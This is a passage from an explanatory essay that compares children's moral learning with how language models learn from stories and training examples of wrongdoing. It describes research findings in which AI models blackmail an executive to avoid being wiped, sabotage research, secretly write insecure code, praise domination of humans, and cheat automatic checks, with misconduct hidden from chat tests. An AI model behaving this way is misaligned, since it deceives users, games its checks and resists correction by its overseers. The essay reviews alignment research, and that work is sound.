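The harm did persist when the bad-AI documents came late in training. The model that read them only in midtraining still chose the bad option 42% of the time after post-training, although it had read only about a tenth as much bad-AI text as the model that scored 21%. Another model read them in a final stage after midtraining and scored 43%. A developer trying to improve a model with stories of bad AIs would therefore take a considerable risk by adding them late.

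Documents showing good AI conduct worked whether models saw them early or late in training. Their benefit survived further training on harmless coding and multiple-choice questions, but they did not reliably protect models against further training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice.

### Temptations that the AI rejects

The researchers instructed the models that wrote the good-AI documents to explain both why the AI acted as it did and why it would not take the other option. Many of the documents therefore describe an AI that considers a wrong act and decides against it. The researchers think this may be part of why the documents worked better than filtering, since the filtered model's training data contained hardly any accounts of an AI facing such a decision.

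In one example, an AI that checks code finds a security flaw. Reporting it will trigger an audit that may also scrutinize the AI. The document explains that keeping quiet would be deception, and the AI reports the flaw. The document also says the AI never considered letting the flaw through to win more freedom for AI systems. So a document can describe a wrong act while denying that the AI was tempted by it.

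The bad-AI documents came from the same instructions, with the two options swapped. They describe the good act and explain why the AI rejected it. Both sets therefore discuss good and bad acts, so the gap between 9% and 51% must come from what the AI chose and its reasons, not from the mere mention of a wrong act. But we can't tell from this whether the good-AI documents would have worked as well without the wrong acts.

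To find out, researchers could write several versions of each document. In the case of the security flaw, these might be:

1. The AI finds the flaw, reports it and explains that this will protect people's data. Nobody mentions keeping quiet.
2. The AI thinks about keeping quiet to avoid the audit, and explains why it won't.
3. The AI considers two acceptable ways of reporting the flaw, and explains why it prefers one of them.

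Comparing the first two versions would show what the rejected temptation adds. The third is needed because the second also contains more deliberation, which might help on its own. If the second version did best, rejected temptation would seem to teach something that a good example doesn't. If all three did equally well, developers could leave the temptation out.

The versions would have to match in length and number, and the rest of the training text would have to contain little about AI, or the models could learn about wrong acts there. The test would also need to change, because a question with two options includes the wrong act. A better test would be to give the model the code to check and observe what the model does. Even then, the separation would not be perfect, because a reader who learns that an AI reported a flaw can work out that it might not have reported it.

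The researchers did try some documents that were closer to plain good examples, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and loyal AI companion. These stories helped much less than the main set. This is weak evidence that the rejected wrong acts matter, because the stories also differed from the main set in other ways. They had little to do with the situations in the test, the AI was often a minor character, and much of the text was about plot and scenery.

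### Good behaviour with and without reasons

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also studied how they respond to temptation when they can take actions. In one test, Claude handles email for a company and learns that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe Claude and is having an affair. Some versions of Claude threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not give in to similar temptations, chosen from responses to thousands of generated scenarios. Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

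They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the resulting behaviour. The model in the new examples also resisted temptation, but it discussed its ethical obligations more. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%.

If practice in resisting temptation were enough, the first set should have worked much better than it did. The result is closer to Aristotle's view that a beginner can do the right thing without yet doing it for the right reasons. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons. Even the plain set includes at least one response that gives a reason, in which the model refuses to sabotage a rival AI because this would compromise its integrity. The best set was also produced under an instruction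 to follow rules, object openly to unfair ones and leave final decisions to people, so the model may have learned some of these habits along with the reasoning.

Kutasov and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that models learned more from good responses in training when those responses followed an instruction to stop at nothing. This fits Milton's idea that trial strengthens virtue.

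The most efficient training examples showed a user facing the dilemma and the model giving advice. In one, a user who protects a power grid from hackers wants to let automated defences do more without human approval. The model declines to name a new limit. It asks what went wrong when an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval instead. Three million tokens of such advice did as well as 85 million tokens of the improved temptations, with misconduct of about 1% in both cases.

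In the advice, the user can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model discusses whether to do it. Nobody has to do anything wrong. This is like a parent talking through a problem with a child before anyone gets hurt. It suggests that a model can learn to resist temptation without practising in the same kind of situation or reading about an AI that gave in.

As a last step, a copy of Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19% rather than 1%. Kutasov and colleagues take this as support for teaching reasons, but the rewriting could also have improved what the answers recommended.

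After training on the advice, a model facing Kyle's threat listed blackmail as its first option and rejected it as manipulative. It also considered and rejected spreading gossip about him, then chose to comply. This answer is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the stated reasons produced the decision. It also shows that the model still had the knowledge to blackmail someone, though the training had changed how it used that knowledge.

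### Good examples without misbehaving AIs

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude took the email scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories usually do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, training on stories in which AIs behave well should reduce this misbehavior.

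Researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, and then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described difficult conversations with users, and they showed the AI's inner thoughts as it set boundaries or dealt with criticism of itself. Adding about 12,000 of these stories reduced misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with training on the other documents alone.

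The researchers' instructions for the documents prohibited examples of misaligned behaviour by Claude or other real models, in case the model learned that this was how it behaved. This makes the experiment the best evidence here that good examples can improve a model without bad ones. The result resembles the one from the children's honesty stories, where the story of George Washington's confession made children more honest but the stories of punished liars didn't.

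However, the model had already been trained on ordinary web text, which includes wicked AIs and people. The prohibition also didn't cover temptation, so an AI in a story could still consider a wrong act and reject it. The experiment shows that *adding* bad examples is unnecessary at this stage, but not that a model never needs any.

It is not clear why stories worked here and did so little in *Alignment Pretraining*. The Claude models are much more capable, so they may be better at applying a story to an unfamiliar situation. Or models may learn more from a story when the AI is the main character and the reader can follow its reasons, as in Anthropic's stories. Kutasov and colleagues admit that they don't know which features matter, and that any stories about kind AIs might be enough.

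Anthropic has used these methods in the models it sells, starting with Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the blackmail scenario or the similar tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the artificial temptations instead, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. This would be expected if practice on one kind of temptation fixes only that kind. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Anthropic changed other parts of its training at about the same time.

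Anthropic has an interest in reporting that its methods work. It wrote the constitution, designed the tests and evaluated its own models, and outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on them. But it also published the 65% blackmail rate and the failure of its first remedy, which a company concerned only with its image would have withheld.

A more serious problem is that the scenarios are artificial. Real executives seldom leave evidence of an affair where an AI handling their email could use it to blackmail them. If Claude does treat the scenario as fiction, a lower rate of blackmail may show only that it now expects a story in which the AI behaves well. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests can't rule out harmful conduct in other situations.

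### Larger models and conflicting lessons

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes OpenAI's less successful attempt to repeat the main experiment of *Alignment Pretraining* on a larger model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of the good-AI documents, another on a similar amount of the bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to solve math and coding problems by reasoning at length, with no safety training.

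On the two-option questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, both kinds of document seemed to help. The two copies trained on documents about AI conduct did at least as well as the third on every test, and neither was consistently better than the other. The copy trained on good-AI documents was less likely to blackmail, but the one trained on bad-AI documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term welfare. When the copies had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, all three were about equal on average.

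OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the possibility of misconduct more noticeable to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily. If so, reading about an AI that gives in to temptation might teach nearly as much as reading about one that resists. This is plausible, since both sets describe the right act and the wrong one. But the third copy read no extra documents, so text about AI without any wrongdoing, or even text about something else, might have had the same effect.

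*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), which shares three authors with *Teaching Claude Why*, is about explaining desired behaviour to a model before showing it examples. Examples are often ambiguous. If Leo gives a truck back while the teacher is watching, he may want to be fair or just to avoid trouble. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the earlier paper found that documents about a model's intended behaviour can influence which lesson the model draws from such examples.

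Baines and colleagues found the same thing in an invented world where an AI assigns shipping jobs to crews. Some models were first trained on documents about AIs that follow a charter that favours the qualified crew with the fewest jobs that year, and others on documents about AIs that pick the cheapest crew. All the models were then trained on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

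This effect was fragile. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, models that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, they still endorsed it about as much as before, so conversation alone would not have revealed the change.

Worked examples also helped more than general descriptions. Two of the charter's seven rules appeared in the documents but never in the later training. The largest model followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a similar model trained without the charter documents. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the worked examples of these two rules with general descriptions of AIs that followed them.

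This doesn't contradict the finding that reasons helped Claude. Anthropic's best training sets combined reasons with examples, and Kutasov and colleagues think the combination works best. The charter's rules are also fairly arbitrary, so a model could hardly work out from their purpose how to break a tie between two crews. Choosing the cheapest crew isn't immoral, so the experiment tests whether a policy lasts, not whether a model has become morally competent.

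Baines and colleagues also replaced the 8,192 examples with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries answers and gets a reward for good ones. The rewards, like the examples, were consistent with both policies. One model trained on text about the charter often discussed it while reasoning, and sometimes quoted it word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

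## Models fine-tuned on wrongful acts

Developers can also train a model to do wrong itself, on purpose or by accident. They usually do this in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples.

### Predicting a wrong and producing one

Suppose a novel about a crooked garage owner contains the sentence "Skip the brake check, nobody will notice." A model pretrained on the novel gets better at predicting this sentence by learning how crooked garage owners talk. Now suppose the same sentence appears in fine-tuning as the assistant's answer to a driver who wanted honest advice. Nothing in the driver's question explains the answer, so the model is likely to learn something about the assistant instead.

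Pretraining and fine-tuning use much the same arithmetic, but in pretraining the model learns to predict every word of a document, whoever wrote it. In fine-tuning, developers often train the model to predict only the assistant's words, so it gets no practice in asking the user's questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) did this in their experiments for *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

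### Insecure code and what came with it

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an experiment they first published in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help with a program, and the assistant replied with insecure code without disclosing the flaw.

After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave none. In some answers, the fine-tuned model called for AIs to enslave humans, and in others it praised Nazi ideology or recommended violence. Betley and colleagues used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad conduct that appears after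 training on one narrow kind of wrongful output.

The most informative control used the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on secure code. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent made the difference, since writing flawed code for a lesson helps the user, but secretly adding flaws to a user's program betrays them.

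The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so the refusal tests that researchers use to compare pretraining data would miss much of this misconduct. It was more frequent in more capable models, from nearly absent in weak ones to about 50% of the time in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in a base model, so it doesn't depend on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

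The eight questions in the earlier experiment, scored by another language model, are weak evidence for conclusions about character. Domingues and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with eight open models, 13 sets of training examples and 3,202 test items. The items covered eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination, and the researchers excluded those too close to the training topic. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the wrongful answers must have caused the misalignment in the other models.

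However, models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in different ways. "Broadly misaligned" may therefore describe several different changes.

### Why the misconduct spreads

When a model learns to write insecure code, it could learn either a habit limited to programming or a general tendency to do harm. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research suggesting that the general tendency is more stable, fits the training examples better and has more influence on how the model predicts its pretraining text. This is plausible because telling malicious speakers from decent ones helps predict much of the text on the web, whereas a special rule about insecure code helps predict very little of it.

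If this is right, depictions of wrongdoing in pretraining data contribute to emergent misalignment, because models learn from them what malicious speakers are like. But pretraining on better stories may not prevent it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents about well-behaved AIs did not reliably protect models against later training on bad advice.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the popular idea that fine-tuning on wrongful acts gives a model an evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most evil answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evil always fell as distance rose. When they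 simply told a model to be evil, distance made no such difference.

Bad advice produced about half as much misalignment on average when it was rewritten as computer code with the same content.

The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual prompts, because the researchers averaged the scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network. Their finding is also better at predicting where misconduct will appear than at explaining why a model that has learned to give bad medical advice should turn malicious at all. Both accounts may be partly right, since a model could learn a general tendency that is strongest near its training examples. Domingues and colleagues point out that supporters of each explanation have used different models, data and training methods, so their results can't yet decide between them.

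### Cheating that the model discovers for itself

In all these experiments, someone supplied the wrongful answers, but a model can discover them itself during reinforcement learning. If an automatic check decides the reward, the model may find a way to pass the check without doing the task, and the reward then makes it more likely to cheat again. Leo's wrongdoing is rewarded in a similar way when he takes the truck, enjoys it and hears no objection.

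*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, which used a realistic training set-up at Anthropic. Models that had learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways. Safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated the misconduct in chat-like tests. But when the models had to carry out tasks, up to 70% of it remained on some tests, so a developer who only talked to the models would have missed the remaining misconduct.

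This is a more realistic danger than the insecure code. Few developers would knowingly train a commercial model on 6,000 acts of sabotage, but many use automatic checks, some of which will have loopholes.

### Saying that the act was requested

The teaching experiment suggests a remedy for training data that developers can't fully clean. They could add an instruction to produce the bad behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Two teams published this idea in October 2025, both calling it inoculation prompting. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried it on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" before each example. Without that instruction, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often in capitals, so it had mostly learned the habit that the instruction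 didn't mention.

Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment, although the model still wrote insecure code. The sentence had the same effect when added to examples of cheating and to examples in which the assistant professed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Those tastes are harmless, but training on them without the added sentence had caused some emergent misalignment. Models can even pick up misalignment from number sequences that a misaligned model wrote, according to *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

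In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested instructions that asked for cheating, flattery, abuse and reliance on a misleading shortcut. In one experiment, they trained a model only on programs that passed a visible test without solving the problem. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly after training than before. It could still learn useful things from the bad programs, such as correct syntax.

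Tan and colleagues think inoculation works by making the bad behaviour less surprising. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability to a flawed program when a user simply asks for help, and 50% when an instruction asks for flaws. The training error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so it is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. With a smaller error, training has less to correct and changes the model's general conduct less.

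Both teams found some support for this. In four of the five cases Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to give better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. Tan and colleagues tried a sentence that was much like a successful one but did not mention errors in the code, and it failed.

A framing doesn't have to justify a wrongful act to limit how far the bad behavior spreads. The teaching request excuses the act, but the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also limits the spread, even though it condemns the assistant. It may be enough for the framing to explain why the assistant would act that way on this occasion.

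Aristotle held that dispositions arise from similar activities, but his principle does not specify which activities count as similar. For these models, writing a flawed program when asked for one and giving one to an unsuspecting user seem to count as different activities, even when the programs are identical.

### When the misconduct comes back

A model that learns to behave badly in a particular context can do so again when that context recurs. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but the rate rose to 7.1% when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect (0.3%), so the teaching frame protected it better than GPT-4.1.

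Innocent instructions sometimes triggered the unwanted behavior in inoculated models. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" sentence gave misaligned answers when instructed to be honest or to seek the truth, though the same instructions had no such effect on the original model. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and the researchers inoculated against them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models never or almost never gave their name as Hitler without an instruction, but nearly always did with the inoculation instruction. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had the same effect, so the words it shared with the inoculation instruction seem to have mattered more than its meaning.

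Diluting the wrongful examples had the same weakness. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The children in Bandura's experiment likewise learned the attack on the doll whether or not they performed it, so a test of ordinary behaviour can miss what a learner would do under other conditions.

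Inoculation may still be worth using. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut the misconduct that came with cheating by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. Dubiński and colleagues suggest it might work better in Anthropic's training, partly because the company's models learn from answers they wrote themselves and reason before answering. In the smaller experiments, training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers rather than another model's lowered the misalignment that the original instruction triggered from 21.6% to 11.6%. Adding written reasoning to a different model's training data lowered the corresponding figure from 18.4% to 3.1%.

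The method also depends on details of wording that a developer might easily get wrong. Wichers and colleagues told a model to behave as if the user's solution were correct, and found the instruction much less effective when they replaced "behave" with "respond". The developer also has to know about the bad behaviour in advance. In two of six models, inoculation increased compliance with later requests for that behaviour. Early results suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

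*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) suggests that the instruction may also fail to draw out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refuses to obey it. If developers add the instruction only to examples that a filter has flagged, the bad examples the filter misses make the trained model show more of the behaviour, according to *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the typed instruction with a specially trained label. This variant helped against cheating in two of three models, but not against agreeing with wrong answers or writing abusive replies.

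### Wrongs as errors to diagnose

Fine-tuning can also present wrongdoing as something for the model to correct. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models to read a prompt and a reply, decide whether the reply was morally wrong, and revise it if so. They based their method on *moral sensitivity*, the part of moral competence that involves noticing the morally relevant features of a situation and understanding why they matter.

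One of their examples is a suggestion to donate a boat so that immigrants can go home. It contains no insult, so a model that looks for offensive words will miss the hostility. The training examples for such cases work through five steps:

1. Identify what the reply proposes or implies.
2. Work out the consequences.
3. Say which moral values those consequences involve.
4. Explain whether the reply violates those values.
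5. Find the part that has to change, and explain how the revision puts it right.

For open insults, a shorter version finds the offensive words and removes them. Chen and colleagues then combined the two versions and tested the models on a task outside their training, repairing harmful replies from other models. The table shows how often a version of GPT judged the revised reply harmless.

| Model | No training, only asked to revise | Trained without written reasoning | Trained with ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Trained with diagnosis |
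|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 57.4% | 60.5% | 66.2% | 90.0% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 50.5% | 88.3% | 70.2% | 90.5% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 60.2% | 88.9% | 76.6% | 94.4% |

Diagnosis helped the smallest model greatly, but in the two larger models it improved on training without reasoning by only 2.2 and 5.5 percentage points. Those two models did worse with ordinary step-by-step reasoning than with no reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to have come from attention to exactly what was wrong, not from the mere presence of reasons.

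Chen and colleagues also tested whether the corrections depended on the diagnosis by replacing the wrongful actions or words a model had identified with random ones. The model's revised replies then stayed closer in meaning to the original wrong. This is modest evidence that the model used its diagnosis, and most studies of moral reasoning in models provide less.

All the trained models were trained on wrongful replies, so the experiment can't show whether those replies were necessary. It also tested whether models could recognize and repair wrongful replies, but a model that can repair someone else's reply might still write a bad one itself. A direct comparison with emergent misalignment would put the 6,000 insecure programs in the user's messages and train the assistant to find and fix the flaws. If the model stayed well behaved, that would be strong evidence that its role in the wrongdoing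 matters more than its exposure to it.

### Dark stories in a conversation

After training, a model can also be given a story about wrongdoing in a conversation. The story doesn't change the connection strengths inside the network, so it affects the model's answers only while it remains in the text the model is working from. Fine-tuning does change them, so its effects can appear in any later conversation.

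Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Bad company corrupts good morals*, gave ten models stories of wrongdoing before asking them standard questions about right and wrong. They used 100 stories of killings adapted from real criminal cases and 200 about everyday wrongs such as deception and invasion of privacy. On average, accuracy fell by 12 to 31%. After the stories of killings, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy dropped from 60% to 49%, while a larger Nvidia model's accuracy hardly changed. Errors increased most on ambiguous cases and on questions about vulnerable people.

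The researchers also placed the stories before requests for advice. A model that would normally tell a bullied student to talk to someone trustworthy became more likely to recommend giving up on getting help. This advice breaks no obvious safety rule, so a filter for harmful content would probably let it through.

It is less clear that the stories corrupted the models' moral reasoning. Yu and colleagues compared the stories only with no story, so they can't rule out that any long, irrelevant text would have lowered accuracy too. Some models became stricter and condemned harmless behaviour, which looks more like confusion than the influence of bad examples. A few scored slightly higher in some conditions, and the researchers counted this as interference too, which makes their hypothesis hard to refute.

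Stories told in the first person lowered accuracy more than third-person versions with the same content. Extra text alone can't easily explain that difference, so the way a story presents a wrong seems to have some effect. A comparison with harmless stories of the same length would still be needed to show how much of the overall drop comes from the wrongdoing.

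## Where the comparison with children fails

Turing (1950) borrowed ideas from child-rearing before Maini and colleagues did. He thought programming an adult mind directly would be slow, perhaps taking sixty people fifty years, so he suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. If the first one learned badly, the experimenter could try another.

Turing didn't expect a machine to be taught the same way as a child. It would have no legs, so it couldn't fill the coal scuttle, and the other pupils would make fun of it at school. He thought the missing legs and eyes mattered little, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

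He also saw that rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching, because a pupil can learn at most one yes or no from each. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, "would probably feel very sore indeed". Similarly, a learner who understands language can be told a moral rule instead of breaking it repeatedly to find its limits. This part of the comparison therefore counts against any need for learners to do wrong themselves.

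Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, revive the idea for language models. They object that developers teach a model nearly everything it knows first and add values afterwards. They would rewrite the pretraining text so that the two arrive together:

1. The text has a first-person frame. Before the novel itself, the model reads "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*."
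2. Facts come as lived experience. The "I" reads about a scientist who falsified data, and sees how one lie required more lies and ruined his legacy.
3. The "I" takes part in conversations, such as one in which a grandfather recommends kindness.
4. The material runs from simple to complex. Definitions of honesty come first, then historical examples of corruption and its consequences, then dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.

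Raising a model this way would still expose it to wrongdoing, since the second and fourth samples both include wrongdoing and its consequences. Aydin and colleagues report no experiment and offer the proposal as an idea to consider. They admit that relying on intuitions about human upbringing is risky, but reply that humans are the only generally intelligent creatures anyone has had to bring up well. That is a good reason to look to children for ideas, but it doesn't show that the ideas apply to models.

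The language of upbringing is now also used for commercial models. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who now works at Anthropic, read Claude's constitution as an attempt "to raise an alien mind to be good". He noted that the document contains only seven absolute prohibitions and relies mostly on cultivated judgement, an approach similar to Aristotle's. Which texts developers should train such a model on depends partly on how much its mind differs from a human one.

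### Learning about people and learning from them

In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes distinguishes between learning *from* others and learning *about* them. A child learns from others when she acquires their competence, and about others when they are only what she studies. Children learn to recognise faces by seeing faces, and this would work just as well if the people they saw had brain injuries that left them unable to recognise anyone. But no child could learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read.

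Children can learn moral norms by watching how people behave or by seeing how people react to mistakes. A Hindu child might work out when to bow to elders by watching who bows to whom, even if the people she watches bow only to get what they want. Or she might bow to the wrong person and notice that the adults look unhappy. In the second case, she learns the norm from people who hold it, whether or not they meant to teach her anything.

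To predict what a judge or a swindler will say next in its pretraining text, a model has to learn some of what each of them knows. If it gives a probability of 10% to the next word of a threat and 10% to the next word of the rebuke that follows, its error is 2.3 in both cases, and training pushes it equally hard towards each. Leo gets unequal feedback, because he loses the truck when he copies Ana but not when he copies the teacher's "That's Ben's".

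The main thing the model lacks at this point is a reason to side with the judge. It can predict what each side would say without holding either view, much as a historian can for an inquisitor and a heretic. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports something similar in finished models. Some models' justifications used the vocabulary of the most advanced stages of moral reasoning, but their choices fitted lower stages.

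A teacher who says "that was wrong" to a child is telling him how to behave, whereas a model trained on the same words in a pretraining document learns what people say after a theft. The words can still be useful, but, as with the warning labels that Maini and colleagues inserted, a later step has to make the model act on them. An example of wrongdoing that isn't marked as wrong is worse than useless, because it trains the model to produce the wrongdoer's words.

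Post-training is closer to how small children are taught, since developers reward some answers and not others. This can work even if the model doesn't understand the reward as approval. Heyes points out that rats and pigeons often keep doing what earned them food long after the food stops, especially if it came only occasionally. She suggests that small children may learn to share in a similar way, but adds that a habit of sharing toys is not yet a general norm of sharing. Likewise, a model rewarded for good answers in one kind of situation has not necessarily learned a norm that it will apply in others.

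### No victim answers back

A child who hits Ben sees him cry, hit back or refuse to play, and an adult may explain why. Nothing like this happens in pretraining, where the model predicts the next word of a document that somebody has already finished, and a wrong guess hurts nobody in the story. Turing thought a pupil without eyes or legs could be educated if teacher and pupil could communicate in both directions, and pretraining doesn't meet that condition.

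Aydin and colleagues recognise this problem. They write that today's models observe social exchanges without taking part, and that people acquire empathy and trust by taking part. But their remedy is a set of scripted dialogues for the model to predict. Suppose the model predicts that the first-person speaker in a dialogue will call the grandfather an old fool. The grandfather isn't hurt, and training only moves the prediction towards the scripted reply, "That makes sense, grandpa." The dialogues give the model more text with good values in it, which may well help, but the model still isn't taking part in a social exchange.

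The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that children learn largely by acting on the world to see what happens. In Cowen and Gopnik (2025), *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she describes a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado, which he bangs and turns over but hardly eats. Many of the unprovoked blows that Dahl filmed also looked like exploration. Gopnik might not agree, since she didn't count a four-year-old pulling his sister's hair as this kind of experiment when Cowen suggested it as a possible example.

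If children sometimes hit others as an experiment, they can vary what they do and see how the victim reacts. A model in pretraining can't vary anything and gets only the reactions that writers chose to record. The souvenir postcard from Duluth did not present the victims' suffering as suffering. This suggests that a harmful document may do less damage if it shows what happened to the victim, even when nobody in it condemns the act.

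The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026) presents Gopnik's case through three stories, about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child. A golem is a clay figure that comes to life and, in many versions, escapes control. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik thinks this is the wrong story for current systems. She prefers stone soup, the folk tale in which a traveller starts with a stone and the villagers add everything that gives the soup its taste. That tale fits her view that AI is a cultural technology, more like a library than a mind.

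A good library has books about poisoners, but it doesn't need moral competence. Its staff only have to think about who borrows the books. A base model is fairly similar to a library in this way, but an assistant is less so, because it writes code and sends email, and in reinforcement learning it tries things and gets results. In Anthropic's tests, some versions of Claude blackmailed executives who planned to shut them down. Once a model acts, the question of what it has learned from its reading is partly a question of how it behaves.

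### A reader who could become anyone

Leo already has a sense of who he is when he hears about a theft, so he can decide that he isn't like Ana, or worry that he is. A base model has no such sense of itself. Aydin and colleagues call it a "mixture of personas", since a suitable prompt can make it write like almost any author in its training text.

Whether a model copies a villain in its training text therefore depends partly on the role it is given in post-training. A chatbot is less likely to copy a cruel sea captain than a lying computer in a film script. Plato similarly worried about sons hearing the tale of Cronos, who overthrew his father. So wrongdoing by characters who resemble the assistant may matter more than wrongdoing in general. The results of *Alignment Pretraining* fit this, although the study did not compare equal amounts of text about human villains and AI villains.

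The first-person frame is meant to give the model a standpoint earlier. It could easily fail in a long book, where "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*" appears hundreds of pages before Captain Ahab leads his crew to their deaths. It could also backfire. Yu and colleagues found that first-person stories of wrongdoing disturbed models' moral judgements more than third-person versions did. A first-person narrator who reads about fraud is probably harmless, but careless rewriting might make the narrator commit it, turning depicted wrongdoing into something closer to enacted wrongdoing.

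### Adult crimes from the first day

Children tend to encounter wrongs that roughly match their stage of development, such as a snatched toy truck at three and a burglary in a story at six. The children of Usme are an extreme exception, but even their first encounters with wrongdoing were not instructions for committing fraud. Developers usually shuffle the pretraining text, so a model may encounter text about genocide and insurance fraud before it can reliably complete a sentence.

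Children also learn from far less language than models do. By the estimate Johnson cites, children learn their language from sentences totaling about 43 million words, assuming ten words per sentence. Sam and colleagues trained their small models on 600 billion tokens, roughly ten thousand times as much. If one token in a thousand belonged to a harmful passage, the harmful passages alone would be about ten times as long as everything the child had heard. The training data would also contain far more condemnation than any child hears. We can use research on children to study the effect of encountering a second or a fiftieth theft, but not a millionth.

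Some researchers nevertheless think models and children develop along a similar path. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that during training, the features a model represents progress from child-like ones to ones identifiable only in adult brains. It also cites a "growth spurt" in the complexity of language between the simulated ages of one and two. The second finding is weak evidence for a shared path, because it came from asking models to talk like children of different ages, which doesn't show how the models themselves develop.

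Even the first finding is about language, and *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that similar learning curves don't establish a shared mechanism. To show that there is one, researchers would have to change the training text or its order and see whether development changes as the theory predicts. The BabyLM challenge makes a start by limiting models to training conditions closer to a child's.

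Models' moral reasoning doesn't much resemble people's. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* compared how often models and people reasoned at each stage of moral development. The average gap was 0.71 on a measure where 0 means identical distributions. These were finished models, which developers had trained to sound reasonable, so the gap is weak evidence about how their moral reasoning developed.

### Distress and making up

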